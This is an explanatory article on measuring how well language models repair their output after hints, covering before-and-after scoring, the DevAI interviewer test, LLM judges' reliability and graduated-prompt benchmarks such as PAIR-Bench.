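# Measuring whether a language model can repair its own output: comparing scores before and after a hint

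## First attempts, hints and revised answers: the basic set-up

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often produce work that is almost right. To measure how well a model can repair such work, some evaluators score its output, send it a short message about a fault, let it revise, and score the result again. They use the difference between the two scores as a measure of the model's ability to refine.

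In a small example, the task is to write a Python function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The model writes `sum(range(1, n))`. A range in Python stops just before its second number, so the function leaves out n itself, and for n = 5 it returns 10 instead of 15. The evaluator runs it on the inputs 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. It passes only the test for 0, where there is nothing to add, so the first-attempt score, measured before the model receives any feedback, is 20%. The evaluator then sends the hint "Your range ends one number too early." The model changes `n` to `n + 1`, and the function passes all five tests. The post-hint score, on the same task and with the same grading, is therefore 100%. The gain is the difference between the two scores, 80 percentage points.

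In *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025) give "fix the off-by-one error" as an example of the minimal suggestions that developers make to one another. Their evaluation imitates such suggestions automatically, and they propose that comparing a model's scores before and after a suggestion shows both how accurate its first attempt was and how well it can refine its answer.

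### The parts of the loop

The model under test makes a first attempt at a task, and a grader scores it. A hint-giver, which may be a person, a program or another model, reads the attempt and writes a hint. The hint is a message about a fault, meant to help the model revise without doing the work for it. The hint-giver often has a reference solution, a known correct answer or program that the model under test does not see. The model revises, usually with access to its earlier attempts and the earlier hints, and the cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

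Researchers fill these roles in different ways. Rontogiannis and colleagues call the hint-giver the interviewer and the model under test the interviewee. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes the attempt, the feedback and the revision. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show the hint-giver the correct answer to find out how much very good advice a model will take. In *RefineBench*, a collection of 1,000 problems from 11 fields, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) base their hints on the grading criteria that an answer has failed to meet.

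| Study | Hint-giver | What the hint-giver works from | Grader | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | The model under test | Its own output | Automatic measures, human preference or GPT-4, depending on the task | A stop condition set for each task, or four rounds |
| Jiang and colleagues, strongest feedback | GPT-4.1 mini | The correct answer, and a worked solution where one exists | Comparison with the correct answer | A correct answer, or ten rounds |
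| Lee and colleagues, guided version | The evaluation program | The unmet checklist items | GPT-4.1, answering yes or no to each item | Five turns |
| Rontogiannis and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini or GPT-4o mini | Reference solution, requirements, program output and error messages | GPT-4o mini, judging each requirement | All requirements met in the interviewer's view, or a set number of rounds |

The stopping rule can make a negative gain impossible. Jiang and colleagues send only wrong answers back for revision and keep every right one, so their scores cannot fall from one round to the next. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, asked models to reconsider both right and wrong answers without a hint, counted the changes in both directions, and found that some right answers became wrong. These losses cannot show up when only wrong answers are revised, so gains measured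 that way are not directly comparable with gains measured when right answers are revised too.

### With and without outside help

In self-refinement, or intrinsic self-correction, a model reconsiders its work using only the task and its own abilities. In guided refinement, it also receives outside information, such as an error message from running the program, a search result, a comment from a person, or a hint from another model.

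Unaided revision and revision with hints can give very different results on the same problems. Lee and colleagues found that over five turns of unaided revision on RefineBench, the scores of the commercial reasoning models of 2025 changed by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. When the evaluation program supplied the unmet checklist items, one of those models, Claude Opus 4.1, gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. The hints restated the criteria that the grader would apply next, so this gain should be interpreted with caution. It does show that the model could act on the criteria once it knew them. Lee and colleagues also tested an intermediate condition, in which the model receives some of the unmet items and has to work out the rest.

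Researchers disagree about what can be learned when the outside help comes from a reference solution. In their critical survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) class such set-ups as unrealistic, because nobody using a model on a real problem already has the correct answer. In their view, these experiments cannot show that self-correction works. Jiang and colleagues deliberately use the correct answer to make the advice as good as possible, which helps to tell whether a disappointing revision comes from bad advice or from a failure to use good advice. Both positions seem sound, because they concern different questions. A hint based on the solution can test how a model uses help, but not how it would manage alone.

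### Noticing, locating and fixing

To repair the summing function unaided, the model must detect that 10 is the wrong total for n = 5, trace the error to the end of the range, and fix it by writing `n + 1`. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, calls these steps error detection, error localization and error correction, and measures them separately.

A hint can supply the first step, the first two, or a good part of all three. "The answer is wrong" tells the model that there is an error. "Look at the end of the range" also tells it where the error is. The hint in the example, that the range ends one number too early, nearly gives the repair as well, so the model only has to write it in Python without breaking anything else. Madaan and colleagues illustrate their method with a similar program, a loop that adds up numbers correctly but slowly. The feedback is that the code is slow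 because it uses brute force, and that the formula n(n + 1)/2 would be better, which leaves very little to work out.

Telling a model only that its answer is wrong can help it revise. In Madaan and colleagues' tests on school mathematics problems, unaided revision added at most 0.2 points, and ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of its own solutions was that everything looked good. The gain rose above 5 points when an outside source told the model whether its current answer was wrong. Even this small amount of outside information makes the refinement guided rather than unaided, and a reader can easily miss it in the description of a method.

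Locating an error is a separate difficulty. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, asked five models to name the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning, or to report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.87%, on tasks simple enough that human annotators without special training almost always agreed. A model that gives hints can have the same weakness. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble finding the first error in a student's solution even when given the reference solution.

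A model may recognise that its solution is wrong and still fail to correct it. In Li's experiment, GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but corrected only 26.8% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. These are small, old models, and the recognition test contained only wrong solutions, so a model inclined to call everything wrong would have done well on it. Even so, Haiku corrected more solutions than it recognised as wrong, perhaps because a model that solves a problem afresh can reach the right answer without identifying its mistake.

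### Grading, and why scores move between runs

Programs are usually graded with a set of tests, which are inputs whose correct outputs the evaluator knows. The measured improvement depends on how the evaluator counts passed tests. If only programs that pass every test are accepted, the summing function scores 0% before the repair and 100% after it, so the same repair raises the score by 100 points instead of 80.

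When a question has a single right answer, software can extract the model's final answer and compare it with the key. Extraction sometimes fails, and Zhang counts a reply without a readable answer as wrong. This rule is reasonable, but it means a revision can gain credit just by stating its answer more clearly. Essays and legal arguments have no answer key, so evaluators split the criteria for a good answer into a checklist. RefineBench uses an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items per problem.

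Increasingly, another language model answers those yes-or-no questions. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by choosing tasks with clear answers, because they considered model judges unreliable and open to gaming. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), a study of automatic homework marking, provides evidence that they can be unreliable. Four OpenAI models each graded the unchanged work of 23 students five times. GPT-4.1 gave 65.2% of the students the same total every time, but GPT-5 did so for only 13.0%, and GPT-5's totals for a single student differed by as much as 5 points. With a judge this inconsistent, a score can rise or fall even when the model has revised nothing.

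A judge's accuracy can also depend on the reference solution it is given. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked physics questions with an average fractional error of about 0.19 when it had no solution to consult, 0.11 when it had a correct one and 0.36 when it had a false one.

The output of the model under test also varies from run to run. The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and picking one at random according to those probabilities. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) explains that a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, and that the same request may produce a renamed variable on one run and a different algorithm on the next. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, which in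 theory makes its output repeatable. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services still return different answers at this setting.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a test of web programming with a simulated user, incidentally shows how large this effect can be. The simulated user responds only after a first attempt has failed, so first attempts should be identical with and without that user. At temperature 0, the first attempt still passed in one condition and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks.

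Changes in opposite directions partly cancel out in an average. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents a family of Arabic-centred models, reports that almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point when each evaluation was run three times. Results on small test sets varied more, and the standard deviation reached 4.2 points on one set of 100 questions. For models that work through tasks in many steps, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) warns that a 3-point rise on a single run may be pure chance. Because of this variation, a model will sometimes succeed on a second try without help, and a simple before-and-after comparison counts that success as an effect of the hint.

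### From self-feedback to outside feedback

Much of the current interest goes back to 2023, when Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine, in which a model revises its output using its own feedback, improved results by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. The gains varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue, based on which reply a judge preferred, rose from 25.4% to 74.6%, while its score in mathematics rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* disputed that models could correct their reasoning unaided and recommended using outside feedback where it exists. Kamoi and colleagues objected that some of the instructions and worked examples Self-Refine used for first attempts did not fit the task, while those for revision did. A poor first prompt lowers the first-attempt score, which increases the measured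 gain.

The general claim that models cannot correct their own output without outside help has since become harder to defend. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) had a model write a proof, list its faults and correct them, repeating the process until the proof passed five checks in a row by the same model. The procedure solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with each of three leading models. The same models had scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each chose the best of 32 of its own solutions. The procedure could start over when it failed, so revision may not account for the whole difference.

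More recent results depend heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found that unaided revision raised scores on every benchmark when they pooled results across their models, with especially large gains on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Zhang tested 29 openly available models and found that unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

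Much of the research has turned to feedback from outside the model. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a move from self-critique towards refinement with external checks, on the grounds that a loop is only as good as its feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) holds both the draft and the feedback fixed to see whether models still differ in how they use them.

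## Scoring a program before and after minimal hints: the interviewer test

Rontogiannis and colleagues released their interviewer test in August 2025, and it appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a large annual AI conference, in March 2026. The test uses programming tasks with several connected parts, such as loading a dataset, cleaning it, training a model on it and saving the result. They argue that the score on a single attempt reflects luck as well as understanding, and that real programmers work by revising their code, so comparing scores before and after hints reveals an ability that the first score doesn't measure.

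### The case for a second score

Most benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, score a single attempt at each task. Rontogiannis and colleagues object that this forces a model to guess correctly straight away, so its score reflects luck as well as understanding. They are right that luck matters. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that when six coding agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) each attempted the same software repairs ten times, an agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. But hints do not remove this luck, because the gain depends on the scores before and after the hint, and chance affects both. An evaluator worried about luck would do better to repeat the first attempt several times and average the scores.

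A better reason to use hints is that an early mistake can hide how well the model handles later steps. A recommendation system, for example, has to load its data before it can train a model, and train that model before it can recommend anything. If the model under test gets the loading wrong, the later parts may fail even if it wrote them well. Repeating the test does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time, for instance because it does not know where to find the dataset. A hint can get it past the mistake so that the evaluator can see how well it handles the rest. But a higher score then partly reflects skill in the later parts, not only skill in repair.

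*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. The developers corrected the agent, reported a failure or interrupted it in half of all turns. Unlike the interviewer, a developer rarely has a finished solution at hand. *SWE-Together* (2026) is closer to everyday use because it takes its tasks from recorded sessions and bases its simulated user's corrections on those the real users made. The ability to revise is worth measuring because developers correct agents so often, but this does not show that the gain in score after a hint measures that ability.

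An earlier interviewer test supports the claim that a second score reveals something new. In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) gave six models mathematics problems and had GPT-4o point out their errors without giving the answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially outscored Llama 3.1 70B, 30.3% to 25.4%, but after two rounds of feedback it trailed, 48.3% to 55.2%. The first score alone would mislead anyone choosing between these two models for work that involves feedback.

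*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on three sets of programming problems and found that the rankings often changed once the models received feedback. On one set, some models moved by four places. The models also started with different information in the two conditions. In the ordinary test, they saw the full problem. In the interactive test, they saw a one-sentence summary, and a simulated user with access to the full problem and a solution supplied missing details. On problems from a collection called APPS, the models passed 33.5% of the tests on average when they saw the full problem. When they worked from the summary, they passed 3.4% with only their own criticism to go on for five rounds, and 42.8% when the simulated user commented on their code. The changed rankings show that the interactive score measures something the ordinary score does not,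 but not necessarily the ability to repair faults, because a model can do well by taking in new requirements without being especially good at repair.

### How the interview works

The tasks come from DevAI, a benchmark for coding agents from *Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). It contains 55 small AI development tasks with 365 requirements in total. Each requirement lists its prerequisites, the other requirements that the program must meet first. These links form a directed acyclic graph, which means that following them never leads back to the same requirement. DevAI had no reference solutions, so Rontogiannis and colleagues added one for each task.

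The interviewee, the model under test, receives the task and writes its first attempt, a complete program in several files with a script that runs them in order. The evaluators run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a faulty program can do no damage, and record its output and any error messages. The interviewer model receives this record along with the program, the requirements and the reference solution, and replies with a short paragraph of hints. The interviewee then rewrites the whole program with its corrections. The cycle repeats until the interviewer finds that the program meets every requirement or the interview reaches a fixed number of rounds. Some interviews lasted at least seven rounds.

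One interview shows why several rounds can be necessary. The model o4-mini had to train a classifier on a well-known set of heart disease records. Its program requested the data from an online library under a name the library did not have, so there was nothing to train on. The interviewer told the model to download the data from the official source or a reliable mirror. Another hint addressed a fault later in the program, which passed text values such as "normal" to steps that accept only numbers. The interviewer later confirmed that the program met all the requirements.

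The interviewer is told to give the smallest hint that would let the interviewee identify its mistake. Each hint should address one concrete problem, starting with any unmet prerequisites. If the same error persists, the interviewer should give more explicit hints and eventually quote code from the reference solution. A model that struggles therefore receives more help than one that understands the first hint, but the final score does not record the difference.

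In practice, the interviewer did not always limit a hint to one problem. In one hint to GPT-3.5 Turbo on a tweet-analysis task, the interviewer criticised the program's data loading, labels, source of word vectors and lack of comments. When a score rises after a hint like this, it is hard to tell which advice was responsible.

A separate judge scores the program. Rontogiannis and colleagues adopted it from Zhuge and colleagues and ran it with GPT-4o mini. The judge divides the program into chunks and uses a numerical measure of similarity to find the chunk that best matches each requirement. GPT-4o mini then reads that chunk and decides whether the program meets the requirement. Because the interviewer decides when the interview ends, it can accept a program that the judge still marks as failing some requirements.

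### The formulas for the two scores

Suppose a task has *m* requirements, r₁ to rₘ. For each requirement rⱼ, the value g(rⱼ) is 1 if the judge finds that the first attempt meets it, and 0 otherwise. P(rⱼ) is the set of its prerequisites. The first-attempt score is

$$S_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(g(r_j)\prod_{p \in P(r_j)} g(p)\right)$$

The symbol ∏ denotes the product of the g values of all the prerequisites p of rⱼ. This product is 1 if the program meets every prerequisite or if there are none, and 0 otherwise. A requirement therefore counts only if the program meets it and all its prerequisites, and the score is the share of requirements that count.

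The post-hint score has the same form. H stands for the hints, and g′(rⱼ), with H as a subscript, is 1 if the revised program meets rⱼ:

$$S'_G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(g'_H(r_j)\prod_{p \in P(r_j)} g'_H(p)\right)$$

The gain is S′ minus S, multiplied by 100 to give percentage points.

### How dependencies magnify a gain

One DevAI task is to write a program that tells whether tweets are positive or negative, using the Sentiment140 dataset. Its five requirements are to load the dataset (R0), clean the text (R1), turn the words into lists of numbers (R2), train a classifier (R3), and save the classifier's accuracy in a file (R4).

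Suppose the model under test writes a program that is correct except that it loads a few made-up tweets instead of Sentiment140. Only R0 fails, but R1, R2 and R3 earn no credit because R0 is a prerequisite for each of them. R4 earns credit because its prerequisites are R1, R2 and R3 but not R0, both in the paper and in the original data from DEVAI-benchmark. The formula requires only that the program meet these three prerequisites, not that they earn credit. The first-attempt score is therefore 1/5, or 20%.

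The judge may be stricter than the formula. Rontogiannis and colleagues say its verdict on a requirement depends on whether the program meets the prerequisites. If the judge marks R1 as unmet because R0 is unmet, and does the same for R2 and R3, R4 also loses its credit and the score is 0.

Now the interviewer writes, "Load the real Sentiment140 dataset." The model corrects the loading step and changes nothing else. The program then meets all five requirements, so its post-hint score is 100%. The gain is 80 points by the formula as written, or 100 points with the stricter judge. If each requirement counted separately, the gain would be 20 points, from 80% to 100%.

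Only those 20 points correspond to something the model did after the hint. The other 60 or 80 points are credit for code that was already in the first attempt. How much of this extra credit there is depends on where the fault lies:

| The only unmet requirement | Its prerequisites | First-attempt score | Gain from repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0: load the dataset | None | 20% (0% with the stricter judge) | 80 points (100 with the stricter judge) |
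| R1: clean the text | R0 | 20% | 80 points |
| R2: turn the words into numbers | R0, R1 | 40% | 60 points |
| R3: train the classifier | R0, R1, R2 | 60% | 40 points |
| R4: save the accuracy | R1, R2, R3 | 80% | 20 points |

In every row, the model repairs one fault and meets one more requirement than before. A model that tends to go wrong at the start can therefore show a larger gain than one that tends to go wrong at the end, even if both are equally good at repairs. Losses grow in the same way, so if a revision breaks the loading step of a perfect program, the score falls from 100% to 20% or 0%.

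A low score is fair for a classifier trained on made-up tweets, because it is of little use to the person who asked for the program. The rule therefore makes each score a better measure of how useful the program is, but makes the difference between the scores a worse measure of how much the model repaired.

The rule also has a large effect on real programs. Human experts assessed three coding systems for Zhuge and colleagues. Counting prerequisites lowered the share of DevAI requirements that OpenHands met by a third, from 42.89% to 28.68%, and MetaGPT's share by more than two thirds, from 22.13% to 6.55%.

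### What happened when models received hints

Rontogiannis and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The conference version gives these average scores, in per cent, for interviews that GPT-4.1 mini conducted:

| Model under test | First-attempt score | Post-hint score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35.45 | 6.64 | −28.81 |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.83 | 53.96 | +7.13 |
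| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.02 | 45.55 | −9.47 |
| o3-mini | 55.76 | 56.68 | +0.92 |
| o4-mini | 50.55 | 58.89 | +8.34 |

The model o4-mini started in third place and finished first. Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute its improvement to its skill in following instructions, which helped it overcome early problems with datasets and software set-up. GPT-4.1 mini started almost level with the leader and got worse with guidance, and they conclude that it has trouble using feedback over several rounds. GPT-4.1 mini was also the interviewer in these interviews, so its hints came from another copy of itself that could see the reference solution. Its score also fell when GPT-4o mini wrote the hints, which makes it less likely that one interviewer's style caused the drop.

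GPT-3.5 lost most of its score. According to the paper, this is because it has a limited context window, forgets earlier corrections and often fails to write out the complete program. The last problem has little to do with understanding a hint. Every revision has to contain the whole program, so a model can make the right correction and still lose credit by leaving out a file that was fine before.

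Rontogiannis and colleagues say their experiments suggest that single-attempt benchmarks "severely underestimate LLM capabilities". The average scores give only weak support for this. The largest gain was 8.34 points, o3-mini barely changed, and two of the five models scored lower after the hints. The average change across all five was −4.4 points, or +1.7 without GPT-3.5. Hints did help fix particular programs, as in the heart disease task, but the benefit across the whole benchmark was modest.

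They also argue that performance on ordinary benchmarks does not carry over to interactive work. By OpenAI's published figures, GPT-4.1 mini scores 24% on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real software, and GPT-4o mini scores 9%. Yet GPT-4o mini finished 8 points ahead in the interviews. Hints may not explain every such mismatch, because o4-mini ranks above GPT-4.1 mini on the ordinary benchmarks but did worse than it on DevAI in the first attempts, before any model had received a hint.

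Some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. The results chart gives each average a margin of between 14 and 25 points. If these margins are standard deviations across the 55 tasks, the standard error of each average is roughly 2 to 3.5 points. The change for o3-mini is well within that range. The gains of 7 or 8 points look more substantial, but confirming them would take repeated interviews. Only the drop for GPT-3.5 is clearly too large to be due to chance.

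### Most of the improvement was in finding data

DevAI sorts its requirements into categories, such as data processing, machine learning methods and visualisation. All five models improved most in the "Dataset or Environment" category, which includes loading the right data. Rontogiannis and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little about recent or obscure datasets for the models to locate them, and that hints based on the reference solution supplied the missing information.

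This fits the example of the tweets, where the model could write every other part of the program and lacked only the data. But a model that learns a dataset's location from a hint may need very little skill in revision to use that fact. The interviewer was instructed to supply the reference solution's code for downloading the dataset, so in some cases the model may only have had to copy it. The category also matters more than its size suggests, because much of the program often depends on loading the data. Outside this category, the models responded to hints in different ways, with no general pattern.

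### How experts rated the hints

Rontogiannis and colleagues asked experts to rate the quality of 100 of the hints written by GPT-4.1 mini, 20 for each model under test. The average rating was 4.32 out of 5. When they repeated the study with hints by GPT-4o mini, the average was 3.48.

The lower-rated hints also helped less. With GPT-4o mini as interviewer, most models gained only slightly, and Rontogiannis and colleagues attribute this partly to weaknesses in the hints. Two interviewers are too few to establish a relationship between ratings and gains, but the results suggest that a gain depends on the interviewer as well as the model being tested. It would therefore be unwise to compare one model's gain under a good interviewer with another's under a poor one.

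The ratings are hard to interpret because the experts had to combine several judgements into one number. On the form, they had to judge whether the hint helped the model past a specific obstacle, whether it gave no more guidance than necessary, and, if it gave more, whether the model would otherwise have remained stuck. A rating of 3 could mean that a hint was useful but revealed too much, or that it was brief but did not help. Only the first kind of hint would tend to raise the gain. At least one message in the study told o4-mini that its program already met every requirement, which is not a hint.

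Average ratings for GPT-4.1 mini's hints ranged from 5.0 in financial analysis and recommendation systems to 3.9 in language processing. Rontogiannis and colleagues link the lower ratings to weaker reference solutions. All six financial analysis tasks had a reference solution that met every requirement, compared with eight of the twelve language processing tasks.

### Errors in the reference solutions and the judge

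According to the judge, the reference solutions met 92.6% of the 365 requirements, and only 41 of the 55 solutions were perfect. Some fell short because they needed datasets that are no longer public. Others were correct but the judge wrongly rejected them, which Rontogiannis and colleagues say happened even with more capable judge models. A faulty reference solution can lead the interviewer to give bad advice, while a faulty judge can deny credit to a model that followed good advice. The 92.6% figure does not separate these two problems, because the same judging method checked the reference solutions and scored the interviews. It does suggest that even a model that does everything right might not reach 100%.

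When Zhuge and colleagues introduced the judge, it agreed with a panel of three human experts on between 84% and 92% of requirements, depending on the coding system and how much information the judge had. This was about as good as a typical member of the panel, since pairs of experts disagreed with each other on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements before they discussed their verdicts. High agreement can also be easy to reach when a system fails most requirements, as MetaGPT did. A simpler judge that rejected nearly everything agreed with the experts on MetaGPT 84.15% of the time. Rontogiannis and colleagues applied the judge to different programs, so its accuracy there may be higher or lower.

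The judge's mistakes largely cancel out in the gain if they are the same before and after the hints, but not if a revision changes how the program looks to the judge, for example by adding comments that make a requirement easier to find. The gains are 7 or 8 points, so even a modest effect of this kind would matter.

Newer models still have difficulty judging long pieces of work. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tested judges on long computer-use tasks, and the best one, GPT-5.5 working as an agent, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9%. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's success rates at recognising good work and recognising failures, so random guessing would score about 50%.

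### Missing comparisons

The interviews have no retry control, so they do not show how much each model would have improved with the same number of extra attempts and no hints. *Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (2026) includes this control. Its absence from the interviews matters most for the models that improved. The scores of GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-3.5 fell, and it is unclear whether the hints caused this or whether rewriting the whole program several times would have lowered their scores anyway.

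Rontogiannis and colleagues present most of their other results as charts, including the scores under GPT-4o mini's hints and the changes within each category. The charts show the direction of the changes clearly, but the averages don't show how many requirements each model repaired and how many it broke. For instance, o3-mini's rise of 0.92 points could mean that its revisions changed almost nothing, or that it made many repairs and nearly as many new mistakes.

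## How much a hint tells, and who writes it

Rontogiannis and colleagues told their interviewer to give the smallest hint that would let a model identify its mistake, but "smallest" can mean several things, including shortest and least revealing. For the function that should add the numbers from 1 to n but stops one number too early, the shortest useful hint is probably "n + 1", which contains the entire repair. "The total is too small for most inputs" is much longer but reveals much less. Limiting the length of hints may therefore lead the hint-giver to supply code.

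The least informative hint is just the word "wrong". Some models can work from that, but when a model can't, the evaluator learns little about how it would use better advice. A hint can instead give the least help that suffices for the model under test, which seems to be what Rontogiannis and colleagues had in mind. The evaluator can't identify such a hint just by reading it, so they have to start with a weak hint and add to it until the model succeeds. Different models then receive different amounts of help, so their post-hint scores are comparable only if the evaluator also records how much help each one needed.

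### Measuring help in bits

Information theory, the mathematics of communication, has a unit for the size of a message. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a program has 16 lines and the fault is equally likely to be in any of them, a hint that names the line supplies 4 bits, because four such questions narrow 16 lines down to one. In general, a hint that picks out a possibility to which the model had given probability *p* supplies this many bits:

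$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

If a model has already narrowed the error to two equally likely lines, the same hint gives it only 1 bit. The size of a hint therefore depends on the model that receives it, which fits the idea of the least help a particular model needs.

An evaluator could estimate how much information a hint must supply by having the model revise its output repeatedly without one. If one in eight revisions is right, a person who picks out the right one supplies 3 bits. If none of a hundred is right, the model probably needs more than 6 bits of help, but the evaluator can't tell how much more.

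Bits measure how unexpected a hint is, not how much work it saves. The exact web address of a dataset is long and arbitrary, so it carries many bits, but copying it into a program takes no skill. A remark such as "try sorting the list first" may carry few bits and still be enough to solve the problem. An ordered scale of hints is cruder but easier to use, and psychologists have used such scales with children for decades.

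### Counting the hints a child needs

The usual starting point is *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age* (2017), a new translation of a 1930s text by the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Vygotsky imagines two children who both reach the level of a seven-year-old on an ordinary test. The tester then helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations. One child solves problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other solves problems only half a year above the original level. Vygotsky concludes that the ordinary test missed a real difference between them.

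Vygotsky calls the difference between what a child can do alone and with guidance the zone of proximate development, better known from an older translation as the zone of proximal development. The 1978 wording, which appears in New Learning Online's *Vygotsky on the Zone of Proximal Development*, defines it as a distance between two levels of problem solving. Like the gain, it has the form of an assisted result minus an unassisted one.

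The comparison with language models has limits. Vygotsky cared about the zone because a child will soon do alone what it can do today with help. An evaluation normally leaves the model's learned parameters unchanged, so a higher score after a hint doesn't predict that the model will later succeed without one. Vygotsky also defended tests that let children imitate an adult, arguing that imitation requires some understanding. This defence is weak for a language model, which can paste in a corrected line that it could not have worked out.

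Elliott (2003) uses "dynamic assessment" as an umbrella term for tests that include instruction and feedback. One of the more standardised forms is graduated prompts, a method associated with Campione and Brown's *Dynamic assessment* (1985). The tester prepares a series of prompts that run from general to specific, and gives them one at a time to a child who is stuck until the child solves the problem. The score is the number of prompts given, and a low score suggests that the child learns easily.

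Graduated prompts reverse Vygotsky's example. Vygotsky gives both children similar help and looks at how far they get, while a tester using graduated prompts sets a fixed goal and counts the help needed to reach it. The interviews by Rontogiannis and colleagues don't quite match either method, because they hold neither the help nor the result constant.

Some testers now skip the before-and-after comparison. *Dynamic Testing of Instructional Needs* (2025) describes a test of 66 schoolchildren, about 11 years old on average, that consists only of the training stage and is scored by the number and type of hints. According to its abstract, people often see dynamic testing as too slow and laborious, which has limited its use. This is much less of a problem with language models, because a program can give the hints and retest the same model with no memory carried over from the earlier test.

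### PAIR-Bench and its six levels of hint

*Benchmarking Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback*, published in July 2026, applies graduated prompts to program repair. Its benchmark, PAIR-Bench, contains 440 faulty Python programs that people submitted to Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Each program runs but gives wrong answers, and initially passes 10% to 55% of more than 100 tests. The programs are 15 to 80 lines long, and the benchmark excludes those with very simple logic.

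GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available OpenAI model, wrote the reference solutions by repairing each program until it passed every test. It had access to the failing tests while it worked. The same model also writes the hints.

The model under test first tries to repair each program without a hint. The first-attempt score is the share of programs that pass every test at this stage. The model's input never includes the tests, the expected outputs or the reference solution. Other people made the original faults in the programs, although the model may add its own.

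If the program still fails, PAIR-Bench sorts the failed tests into groups. Two tests belong together if the reference solution runs the same lines of code on both, if their correct answers have the same general form (a single value or a grid, for example), and if the program fails both in the same way, such as by crashing or by printing the wrong number of lines. When this produces too many small groups, the benchmark drops the first criterion, then the second if necessary. The paper acknowledges that the groups are only a rough guide to the underlying bugs. They give each hint a definite target, starting with the largest group.

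The hint-giver receives a few tests from the chosen group and an instruction to write at one of six levels. The paper illustrates them with a program that miscounts repeated values:

| Level | What the hint reveals | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Symptom | The wrong behaviour | The result is too large, so the program may be counting something extra. |
| 2. Input pattern | The kind of input that causes it | It goes wrong when the same value appears twice. |
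| 3. State tracking | What the program fails to keep track of | It forgets too much about repeated values between passes through the loop. |
| 4. Fault location | The suspicious part of the code | Look at the loop that changes the count after each value. |
| 5. Conceptual correction | The missing idea or condition | One appearance of a value needs different treatment from several. |
| 6. Repair direction | How to change the program, without code | Make repeated values add up instead of replacing one another. |

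The benchmark uses two methods to keep each hint at its level. The first is to limit what the hint-giver can use. At level 2, for instance, it gets features of the failing inputs and the wrong outputs, but no information about where the suspicious code is. The second is to check the finished hint and reject it if it reveals something reserved for a higher level, as a level 2 hint would if it pointed to a particular loop. The hint-giver tries again until a hint passes or it runs out of attempts. The paper gives no rejection rate, so it is hard to judge how much the check contributes.

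### How the level rises and falls

The first hint is at level 1. If the revised program still fails any test in the group, the next hint is one level higher. If the whole group passes, the benchmark moves to the largest remaining group and starts one level below the hint that worked, or at level 1 if that hint was at level 1. Groups that start failing again rejoin the remaining groups. In the main experiment, a group gets at most three hints and a program at most ten.

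Under these limits in the published algorithm, a model that makes no progress on its first group receives hints at levels 1, 2 and 3 before the benchmark sets the group aside. The next group starts at level 3. A model therefore receives the most explicit hints only after failing repeatedly on the same program, and never for the first group it attempts.

The hint-efficiency score turns the levels into points. If a model repairs group *g* after a hint at level ℓ, it earns

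$$h_g = 7 - \ell_g$$

and it earns nothing for a group it never repairs. The score for a program is the average over all the groups the model attempted. Suppose a model repairs one group after a level 1 hint and another after a level 3 hint, and fails to repair a third. It earns 6, 4 and 0 points, so its hint efficiency is 3.33.

The hint level that worked may be higher than the model needed. After a repair at level 5, the next group starts at level 4, where the model can earn at most 3 points even if a level 1 hint would have been enough. A success at level 3 may also be partly due to the two earlier hints, which the model can still see, or to having a third try.

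The six levels order the kinds of hint plausibly, but treating them as equal steps is another simplification, because nobody has shown that each step adds the same amount of help. In a 15-line program, naming the suspicious loop may help very little, whereas describing the lost information at level 3 may make the repair obvious.

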